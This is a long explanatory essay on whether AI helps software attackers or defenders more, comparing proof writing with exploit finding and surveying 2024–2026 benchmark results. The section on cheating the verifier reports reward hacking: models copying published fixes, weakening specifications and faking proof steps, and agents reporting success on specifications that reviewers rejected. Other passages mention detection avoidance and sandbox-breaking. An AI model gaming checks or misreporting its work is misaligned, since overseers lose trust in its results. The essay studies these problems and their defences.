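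Buterin wants developers to keep the core small, or even shrink it, and to use the added ability AI gives them to make it safer. Besides operating-system kernels, his candidates for the core include Ethereum, systems for connected devices, and hardware for computations that don't need much speed. He accepts that if the core fails, everything fails, including people's data and money. An error in its specification would therefore do more damage than an error anywhere else. He doesn't measure how well such isolation withstands attackers in practice.

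Proofs can also help without blocking every attack, because an attack has to be worth its cost to the attacker. In an example from Böhme and Moore's model, there are 25 possible attacks. The cheapest costs the attacker $15,000, each of the others costs $1,000 more than the one before, and the defender loses $25,000 per successful attack. A defender who knows these costs needs to block only the 11 cheapest attacks, because the other 14 cost more than $25,000 each and wouldn't be profitable.

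AI could undo this protection by making attacks cheaper. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, halving the attacker's costs would make all 25 attacks profitable, because even the most expensive would cost only $19,500.

Varian reaches a similar conclusion for a contest whose outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The attacker gives up if the defender has the lower ratio of effort cost to stakes, where the stakes are what the defender could lose and what the attacker could gain. Otherwise, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible and the attacker keeps going. AI lowers the defender's costs by writing proofs and the attacker's by finding exploits, so the result depends on whose costs fall further.

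### Where isolation doesn't help

Isolation achieves nothing when every program has the same privileges. If one administrator account controls every machine on a company's network, a flaw that exposes that account puts the whole company at risk. In the formula above, r is then 100%, and 50 unproved parts again give the attacker a 99% chance.

Some programs also need access to what an attacker wants. An email program has to read its owner's email, so an attacker who takes it over can read the email too, even if the sandbox and the kernel have no flaws.

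Programs in separate sandboxes may still share a runtime, the software that executes them. A flaw in the runtime then affects all of them, and if the runtime also enforces the boundaries between them, the attacker can cross those boundaries. Such a runtime is effectively part of the core and would need a proof too, which can make the core much larger than its designers intended.

Attackers who steal a password don't need a software flaw. A proved kernel will let them do whatever the password's owner may do, because its specification requires it to obey that user. The same is true when an attacker tricks an employee into transferring money or granting access. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites British government figures that only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, and only 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in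 the previous year.

### Organisations that run old software

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* mainly discusses "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. A proved program protects an organisation only after the organisation has replaced its old program, which usually takes much more work than installing a patch. Organisations that struggle with patches could therefore take years to adopt proved code, even if it were free.

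So far, organisations that neglected security were often taking a reasonable risk. Vulnerable organisations far outnumbered skilled attackers, and an attack on a small firm rarely justified an expert's time. AI makes such attacks cheaper and reduces the need for experts. It also lets attackers develop exploits sooner, which leaves organisations less time to install patches.

Many of these organisations spend more on security only after an attack. Böhme and Moore show that waiting can be rational when a defender doesn't know which part is weakest, because the first attacks reveal where to invest. In their example with moderate uncertainty, defenders who could add protection later started with nine defences, while those who could invest only once started with 12. The defenders who could add protection later suffered attacks in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but earned a higher return on their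 security spending. However, each attack in the example costs the defender $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million, so the strategy makes no sense for a company that a single attack could ruin.

Proving some organisations' software correct could make matters worse for those that adopt proofs late. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* expects leading technology companies to adopt new defences such as formal verification fairly quickly. Attackers may then turn to organisations that still run unproved code, just as card criminals looked for easier victims after the introduction of PINs. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* models this situation as a "weakest target" game, in which attackers go after whoever has the least protection.

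Organisations rarely have to compensate customers whose data they lose in these attacks. Varian's analysis suggests that making organisations pay for every failure wouldn't generally solve a weakest-link problem. He recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a minimum standard of care and only those who fall below it pay for the damage.

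## Is exploit finding or proof writing easier for AI to learn?

AI developers can use the same method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to train models to find exploits and to write proofs. A verifiable reward is a training signal that a machine can compute reliably, such as "the program crashed" or "the checker accepted the proof". How fast a model learns a task depends partly on how good this signal is.

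### How the training works

The developer pairs each task with a verifier, a program that checks solutions. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating such tasks, describes how the model makes several attempts at a task and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

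One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares the reward r of each attempt with the rewards of the other attempts at the same task, and gives the attempt the weight

(r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of eight attempts succeeds, that attempt gets a weight of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the task. A task is therefore useful for training only while the model solves it sometimes but not always.

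### Crashes and accepted proofs as signals

Memory errors provide a very reliable signal. AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program, stops the program when it touches memory it shouldn't. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic model found 112 bugs in Firefox with the help of such checks, all of them real.

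But rewarding a model for any crash would teach it the wrong skill. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on its models of that name, describes training them to reproduce known vulnerabilities. The model gets a program and a description of a flaw and has to construct an input that triggers it. Large C and C++ programs can crash in dozens of ways, so if any crash earned the reward, the model could get it without triggering the described flaw.

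One existing test accepts an input if it crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched one. This test rejects correct inputs when the patch is incomplete, and it can give a wrong result when the two versions differ in other ways. Xiaomi also ruled out using a language model as the judge, because the model's answer for the same input varied between runs. Instead, the training system gives the reward only if the type of memory error and its location in the code both match the original bug report.

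The signal for a complete attack can be a change in what the attacker can do. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trains an agent to gain full control of a Linux machine, rewarding it mainly for confirmed administrator access. In hacking contests, the equivalent is a "flag", a secret text that a contestant can read only after breaking in.

An accepted proof is an equally exact signal, and it covers every input. Besides proof assistants, developers can use program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus. These turn a program and its specification into many small logical statements, called proof obligations, and pass them to a solver that tries to prove each one automatically. The programmer or model usually has to help by writing invariants and other annotations.

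### How often early attempts earn a reward

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained open Qwen models to write Dafny programs with proofs and to add missing proofs to finished programs. Their largest model could write and prove 66.1% of the test programs, which were mostly textbook algorithms and small libraries. When it had to add proofs to models of changes to real Python projects, it succeeded only 3.1% of the time. At that rate, eight attempts per task would solve about 22% of the tasks if all were equally hard.

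To get a signal from failed attempts, Ma and colleagues gave partial credit for the obligations that the solver could prove. Suppose a program has two obligations about its result and four about memory safety, and the solver proves one of the two and all four. The first group has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.5, so the score is

(1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 4/4) / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

A pass-or-fail reward would be zero. The two kinds of reward led to very different results when the model had to write both the code and the proof:

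| Training method | Proof only | Code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating finished proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

These figures are slightly inflated because Ma and colleagues chose the best version from each training run by its results on the test programs. Even so, imitating finished proofs made the model worse, presumably because a finished proof doesn't show what to do when an attempt goes wrong. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes another way to give partial credit, in which a model learns to break a theorem into smaller ones and each breakdown receives a progress score.

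Exploit finding also allows partial credit. Carlini and colleagues grade crashes on five levels, from a simple crash to full control of the program. They use this scale for testing, but developers could also use it for training. Partial credit is harder to give before the first crash, because an input that nearly triggers a flaw often produces the same output as a harmless one. Developers could reward the model when an input reaches the function containing the flaw, but reaching it is only weak evidence that the input is close to causing a crash.

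### How many tasks exist, and how long attempts take

Exploit finding has more ready-made tasks than proof writing. Xiaomi drew on OSS-Fuzz, which continuously fuzzes open-source software and has collected tens of thousands of bugs that people have confirmed. Ma and colleagues had 782 proof-repair tasks and 750 code-writing tasks in Dafny, and another 500 programs based on Python projects.

Developers can now generate proof tasks automatically. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents solve 2,356 programming puzzles in Rust and translate the solutions into Lean. For 2,045 puzzles, the Rust and Lean versions passed the tests and gave the same outputs. Another agent then wrote 11,533 statements about these programs, some deliberately false. Their prover, EasyProver, proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements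 when given 30 minutes for each, so the tasks are difficult but feasible.

But these tasks leave out much of what makes real systems hard to verify. For example, the translation doesn't support hash tables or programs that freely use several references to the same memory. The bugs in OSS-Fuzz, by contrast, come from software that people use.

The time per attempt doesn't clearly favour either side. Once Lean's mathematical library is loaded, EasyProver can check a step in about 0.2 seconds, and running a program on a single input is usually fast too. Deciding what to try next takes longer. EasyProver's hardest proofs needed more than 300 agents, while Xiaomi's models produced 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per attempt on average across all kinds of training tasks. For Xiaomi's larger model, grading used only 12.7% of the compute, even though some of the grading used language models.

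### One failing input or all inputs

Finding a bug and ruling out bugs are logically different tasks. If S(x) means that a program behaves correctly on input x, the two claims are:

- There is a bug: for some x, S(x) is false.
- There is no bug: for every x, S(x) is true.

One failing input, such as one found by fuzzing, proves that a program has a flaw, but passing tests can't prove the program correct unless they cover every input. Saghir argues in *The verification asymmetry* that this difference is why AI improves quickly at attacking software and slowly at defending it.

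A proof lets a machine check the second claim in a finite number of steps. The model then has to find one proof, just as an attacker has to find one input. Both are certificates, meaning evidence that is easier to check than to find.

Solvers show how this works on a small scale. Suppose x and y can each be true or false, and a solver has to satisfy four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
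4. not x or not y

A solver can prove that a solution exists by showing one, but these conditions have no solution, so it needs an argument. If x is false, condition 1 requires y to be true and condition 2 requires y to be false, so x must be true. But if x is true, conditions 3 and 4 also require y to be both true and false. A checker can follow these two steps without searching.

A proof can be far longer than an input that triggers a flaw, though. Any message with a large enough n triggers the flaw in the 64-byte buffer, while the proof of seL4 was 200,000 lines long.

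Some true properties are very hard to prove. For example, a program might take positive whole numbers a, b and c and a whole number n greater than 2, and write outside a buffer if aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. If the program can handle numbers of any size, it is memory-safe only because Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that theorem.

Other true properties have no proof in a given system, so even a better AI couldn't prove them there. For example, a program could go through every possible Lean proof and write outside a buffer if one of them proves a contradiction. If Lean's logic is consistent, the program never writes outside the buffer. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so no Lean proof can establish that the program is safe. More generally, Alan Turing showed that no procedure, which includes any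 AI, can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. The same limit applies to deciding whether a program will ever make a memory error.

Programmers rarely write software whose safety depends on such questions, because they usually have some reason to believe that their code works. Proofs are more often difficult because they depend on many definitions spread across a project. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 theorems from 23 software-verification projects and found that the models failed more often when a proof depended on more of the project's own code.

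### Cheating the verifier

Models can learn to get the reward without doing the task. During Xiaomi's training on ordinary programming tasks, models sometimes downloaded a newer version of the program and copied the published fix. Xiaomi had an AI agent search the training environments for such shortcuts, blocked the ones it found, and repeated this until the agent found no more. A model that reproduces a known vulnerability may also be remembering the solution, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues test for flaws nobody has found before.

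The simplest ways to cheat at proof writing are to weaken the specification and to tell the verifier to assume what the model should have proved. Ma and colleagues check every submission for both. A complete, honest proof scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. If the model changed the specification, the score is at most 0, even when the verifier accepts the program. If the model assumed a missing step, the score is at most −2, which is lower than the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

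A model could also exploit an error in the proof software. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how the security company used an error in Lean to produce a false proof that appeared to be checked. When extracting a piece of text from an extremely distant position, Lean's compiled code returned the whole text, but under Lean's logical definition the result should have been empty. The two results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

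The error was outside Lean's kernel, the small part that checks proofs, and the false proof listed an extra axiom, that the compiler can be trusted. EasyProver's final check accepts only axioms from an approved list, so it can reject such proofs. Lean's developers fixed the memory error within hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) addresses the same problem for solvers. Verus accepts a program if the solver z3 reports that no input violates the specification, so an agent rewarded for passing Verus could benefit from any error in z3. Tobias Philipp, of the German security company secunet, had AI agents modify z3 to produce a certificate with each such answer and write programs to check the certificates.

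For the main certificate formats, the agents wrote a checker and proved it correct in Isabelle, then wrote a faster one in Rust and verified it with Verus. Because Verus relies on z3, the checkers also had to check the certificates from their own verification. People reviewed the specifications but none of the code or proofs.

The checkers accepted the certificates for all 3,726 solver queries from 20 programs, in about the time Verus needed to verify those programs. Three of the programs were the checkers themselves, and the other 17 were small examples written by Philipp or the agents, so the result is little evidence of how the system would handle other people's software. The work also uncovered errors in five solvers, including z3, and in three existing proof checkers.

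Philipp then tested whether false results could get through. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but 14 of 17 attempts to exploit the tools around them succeeded. These attempts involved changing a specification, hiding an assumption, writing a test that checks nothing or altering the reported verdict. All 17 failed after repairs, but Philipp had designed the repairs for exactly these attempts. He used the system only to check finished work, but a developer could use the same checkers to compute rewards for training models.

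### No reward for the right specification

Philipp's system prevents agents from changing a specification after its review, but it can't show that the specification was right. The agents had to write a formal definition of the meaning of part of Verus's internal language. Independent reviewers rejected four of six versions of this definition, even though the agents' own tool had reported complete success every time.

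Ganguly and colleagues give the agent that writes their statements a partial training signal. They ask it for a true statement or a false one, and reward it if the prover confirms that the statement is true or false as requested. But a true statement can still be too weak to be useful.

Exploit finding partly avoids this problem because a memory error is a mistake in almost any program. But bypassing a login doesn't cause a crash, so someone has to define a break-in before an AI can be rewarded for finding one. This is still easier than specifying a proof, which requires a precise rule for who may log in and how, because the developer only needs to recognise one clear violation, such as a stranger reading the administrator's files.

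### The claim that attackers have better signals

Sergej Epp's *Winning the AI Cyber Race* argues that AI is improving faster at attacking because attackers can easily tell whether they have succeeded. Epp relies on a rule he attributes to the AI researcher Jason Wei: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* gives sudoku as an example of a task that takes much longer to solve than to check.

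Epp contrasts this with a company that monitors a million events a day, of which one in 100,000 is malicious. A detector that catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will find nearly all ten attacks but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. A model trained on everything the detector flags would therefore learn mostly noise.

Saghir adds that an attack the model misses looks, at first, the same as no attack. Developers could train an attacking model and a defending model against each other so that the defender learns what it missed, but it would learn only about attacks that the attacking model can produce.

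These are good arguments about monitoring, but proof writing is a different kind of defence. If a model's proof of memory safety is wrong, the checker rejects it immediately, so defenders don't have to wait for an attack to find out. Saghir mentions formal proof only briefly, saying it may not scale. Epp himself recommends that defenders create more tasks with clear answers, for example by writing machine-checkable rules about a system.

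Exploit finding still has the advantage that its tasks are more realistic and depend less on specifications. This advantage is much smaller than the one Epp describes, and proof writing can draw on a source of progress he doesn't consider.

### What mathematics contributes

Developers train models to write formal mathematical proofs, and the proof assistants that check these proofs can also check proofs about software. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, following the argument that Andrew Wiles published in 1995. The proof has about 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic says the agents used a general-purpose research model and produced about six billion tokens of output.

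According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities. Two independent programs checked the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which others and keeps statements separate from proofs, so many agents can work at once. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones. Large software proofs also consist of thousands of connected statements, so these methods should help there too.

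But the agents were translating an argument that mathematicians had already explained in detail. Most programs have no written explanation of why they are correct, so agents would have to work that out themselves. Mathematicians also share one large library of definitions, while each software project tends to have its own.

Xin and colleagues found that this difference matters. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained for mathematics, proved only 5.6% of their software theorems, while the general-purpose model Gemini 3 Pro proved 41%. Gemini had an advantage in this comparison because it had three rounds to correct its mistakes using Lean's error messages. Specialised provers don't always do worse, however. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the specialised prover Aristotle did slightly better than Gemini.

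Later results with general-purpose models are more encouraging. EasyProver used Claude Fable 5 without additional training and solved nearly every task in established tests of mathematics and program verification. Galois' earlier *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that a general coding agent could write proofs surprisingly well, although an expert still had to guide it. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) moves the core of the CompCert compiler and its proofs from Rocq to Lean, partly so that agents can use Lean's mathematical library when they extend verified software.

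### Dedicated training or general ability

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit vulnerabilities. They attribute these skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and say the same improvements made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities. If they are right, attackers and defenders will both benefit from each new general-purpose model, and a developer can't improve a model's coding without also making it more useful to attackers. But models may not get better at exploiting and repairing vulnerabilities at the same rate.

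Other developers have trained AI directly for security. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, and Xiaomi has trained AI to reproduce bugs. Ma and colleagues showed that dedicated training also works for proofs, so which skill AI learns faster depends partly on which training developers choose to fund.

Developers may also be able to limit one skill during training. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. Opus 4.7 was less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but the two models differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from that training. Even if the method works, it limits only the models of developers who use it.

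## How fast has AI improved at finding and exploiting flaws?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models on security tasks of increasing difficulty since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by 2025. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

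People designed these tasks to be solvable. Results on real software are more relevant to attacks but harder to compare, because they depend on how thoroughly earlier testers had searched the program, what help the model had and how much the model's developer spent. They also involve both finding flaws and turning them into exploits, two abilities that improved at different times.

### From one flaw to 500

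In November 2024, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google's researchers had narrowed the search by giving the agent recent changes to the code and asking it to look for related mistakes. SQLite's developers fixed the error before it reached an official release.

One discovery doesn't show how many flaws an agent misses. DARPA, the US defence research agency, could measure this in its AI Cyber Challenge because the organisers planted flaws in open-source programs. In the 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers also supplied test harnesses, so the systems didn't have to write their own.

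Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). A flaw counted as found if any team found it. In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave lower figures for the final, 77% and 61%, because it counted 70 planted flaws, a number DARPA later corrected. Better AI explains only part of the improvement since the semifinal, because the organisers also changed the programs and relaxed the limits on how teams could run their systems.

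Zhang and colleagues also ran an ordinary fuzzer, without AI, on the same flaws. It found 34 of the 63: 30 of the 40 in C programs, but only four of the 23 in Java programs, whose inputs often need a more complicated structure. The fuzzer's task was easier than that of the teams' systems, because Zhang and colleagues ran only the harnesses that led to a flaw. Still, finding more than half of the planted flaws didn't require AI. Several systems also broke down during the final, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that reliably applying the basic techniques would have been enough to finish in the top three.

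DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task, meaning one successful submission. A submission could be a patch, a verdict on a bug report, an input that triggers a flaw, or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total and found 18 real flaws in addition to the planted ones. Counting both kinds, that is about $5,000 per distinct flaw, including the patches.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, severe flaws in open-source libraries. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* reports that the model had debuggers, fuzzers and other standard tools, but no specific instructions on how to use them. An Anthropic employee or an outside researcher confirmed each flaw. The model found a flaw in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, by searching the history of changes to the code after fuzzing and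 reading the code had turned up nothing.

Nobody had planted these flaws, so the total doesn't show what share of the existing flaws the model found. Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues put its success rate near zero when it tried to develop exploits on its own.

### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months later, in April 2026. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a program's source code and a running copy of the program, isolated from the internet. They then used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-rated. Another copy reviewed their reports and discarded the trivial ones.

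About 1,000 such runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network, the same flaw antirez used as an example. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the $20,000 is the more useful figure.

Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that processes video, cost about $10,000. One of the flaws they found had been in the code for 16 years, even though FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs. Triggering it takes a video frame with 65,536 sections, while normal frames have a handful. Carlini and colleagues don't consider this flaw critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

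CyberGym compares models on a fixed set of 1,507 known vulnerabilities. The model gets a description of each vulnerability and has to write an input that triggers it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% in Anthropic's own tests.

The real difference is probably smaller. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by an independent research group, uses a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which reduces the gap from 16.5 points to about nine. Epoch AI also found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and it suspects that the best models are already near the highest score the test allows. If so, CyberGym can no longer measure the differences between them.

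### A better search or a bigger one?

Many more flaws became public after Mythos Preview arrived. Epoch AI counted the severe vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. In June it was about 1,300, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Mythos Preview (Emberson, 2026, *Disclosed CVEs*).

But spending on searching for flaws also rose. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models through Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers early access to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for a search on that scale.

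The strongest evidence for this view comes from curl, a data-transfer program that is among the most heavily checked in the world. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and reported four others that turned out not to be vulnerabilities. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more or subtler problems than the earlier tools. The security start-up AISLE also reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. This is weaker evidence, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

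Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers but said the model had found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities but that its predecessors were too. In its view, the clearer improvement was that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, which saves reviewers a lot of work.

The overall accuracy of the reports is harder to judge because most went unreviewed. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by 22 May 2026 outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates and confirmed 90.8% of those reviewed. By November they had reviewed more than three times as many and confirmed 94%. Echo, a software company that analysed the May figures, doubts that the reviewed candidates were a random sample. If Anthropic sent the most convincing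 ones first, a smaller share of the rest may be real.

The model's severity ratings also look less reliable when the software's maintainers judge them. Carlini and colleagues found that security contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. But among 27 flaws that later received official identifiers, maintainers or independent scorers changed the rating of 14, and the model had overstated 13 of those. It had rated eight flaws as critical, and only one of those ratings held. In one case, the maintainers lowered the rating from critical to low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal password to exploit the flaw. The source code doesn't always show such conditions.

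### The jump in writing exploits

The evidence of a leap is much stronger for exploits. Four tests from spring 2026 compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6:

- **Firefox:** the models started from known crashes in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. They had five attempts at each of 50 flaws.
- **ExploitBench:** researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Bugcrowd chose 41 repaired flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The models received a vulnerable version and the patch.
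- **ExploitGym:** researchers from four universities and institutes collected 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many other programs. The models had two hours for each, and received a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it.
- **OSS-Fuzz:** the models had to find a flaw themselves and cause the worst crash they could. They had one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects.

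The table counts only exploits that let the attacker run code or take full control of the program.

| Test | Protections | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Browser sandbox removed | 2 of 250 attempts | 181 of 250 attempts |
| ExploitBench | V8's sandbox on | 0 of 41 flaws | 21 of 41 flaws |
| ExploitGym | Main protections off | 15 of 898 flaws | 157 of 898 flaws |
| OSS-Fuzz | Current, fully patched programs | 0 programs | 10 programs |

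The Firefox result is 72.4% against less than 1%. That is a ratio of about 90 to one, but two more successes by Opus 4.6 would have halved it. The test did not measure the ability to find flaws or escape the browser's sandbox, since the models began with a known crash and Anthropic had removed the sandbox. Help Net Security says that Anthropic designed and ran the test and that nobody outside the company has replicated it.

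ExploitBench addresses some of these objections. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a program scores each exploit and repeats it with different memory layouts, so an exploit that relies on a lucky address fails. Anthropic tested its own models but gave the complete records to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results. V8's sandbox was on, and Mythos Preview was the only model that could reliably escape it. Taking over V8 still gives an attacker only about as much control as taking over one browser tab.

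Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym, but this understates its ability because many of the flaws can't be used to run code. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that 60–70% can. If the share is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited 27% of the usable flaws and Opus 4.6 about 3%. When Cheng and colleagues also counted successes that used a different flaw from the intended one, the totals rose to 226 for Mythos Preview and 36 for Opus 4.6.

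Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attack the Linux kernel. Starting from one known flaw, the model found a second and combined the two into an exploit that gave full control of the machine. This took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. The model had less success with software that isolates a cloud provider's customers from each other, where it found a memory error but couldn't turn it into a working exploit.

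Epoch AI combined about 15 security tests, mostly about exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons found the two models nearly equal, partly because they used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

A later version of Mythos Preview also did better in AISI's simulated network attacks. The first version AISI tested couldn't complete a second simulation, called Cooling Tower. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version completed it in three of ten attempts and succeeded six times on the 32-step attack, up from three. These networks had no staff or software trying to stop the attack, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether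 Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

### The models of autumn 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of security risk that the company calls "Critical", according to its safety report (OpenAI, 2026). A model reaches this level if it can either write working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a goal.

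The rating was based partly on a test on an operating system with extra protections. Astra found several flaws and combined them to get from an ordinary user account to full control, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the outside security company Irregular, reports weaker results against the best-protected systems. Astra solved all of the tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but its successes didn't extend to fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52% for avoiding detection, compared with Sol's 51%. The two assessments don't necessarily conflict, because a system can have extra protections without being fully hardened.

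Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. They share the same underlying model, but Fable blocks requests to write exploits, so the security results are for Mythos. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in a test by Anthropic, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. The share of missed flaws fell from 18.7% to 10.4%, though both models may have remembered some of the flaws from training.

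Results on previously unknown flaws suggest that the improvement is real. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla said that each round of searching Firefox with Claude models had left fewer and subtler flaws, yet Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many as Mythos 5.1 had. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found. Both statements come from Anthropic's announcement of the model, and neither includes the cost of the searches.

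Radare2, a program for analysing other software, fared very differently from curl. Its main maintainer had fixed the flaws found with OpenAI's security tools early in 2026. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) recounts that the maintainer signed the project up for a free search by Anthropic in October and received 372 reports two weeks later. Each came with an input that reproduced the problem, and the maintainer spotted no false alarms. An earlier AI search therefore doesn't guarantee that few flaws remain to be found. The two cases don't show how much of the difference was due to a better model, because radare2 has more than a million lines of code and one person maintaining it as a hobby, while curl has about 240,000 lines and had been checked far more thoroughly.

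Models outside the leading American companies have improved too. Anthropic found in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, came close to Mythos Preview in tests of exploit writing, according to *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026).

### What a growth rate can be fitted to

AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then calculates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

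If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/d)

The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, it would reach 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI said it couldn't tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

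An exponential curve suits task length better than it suits most measures, because task length has no natural upper limit. The doubling time of 4.7 months doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out a single model changes it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months for programming tasks.

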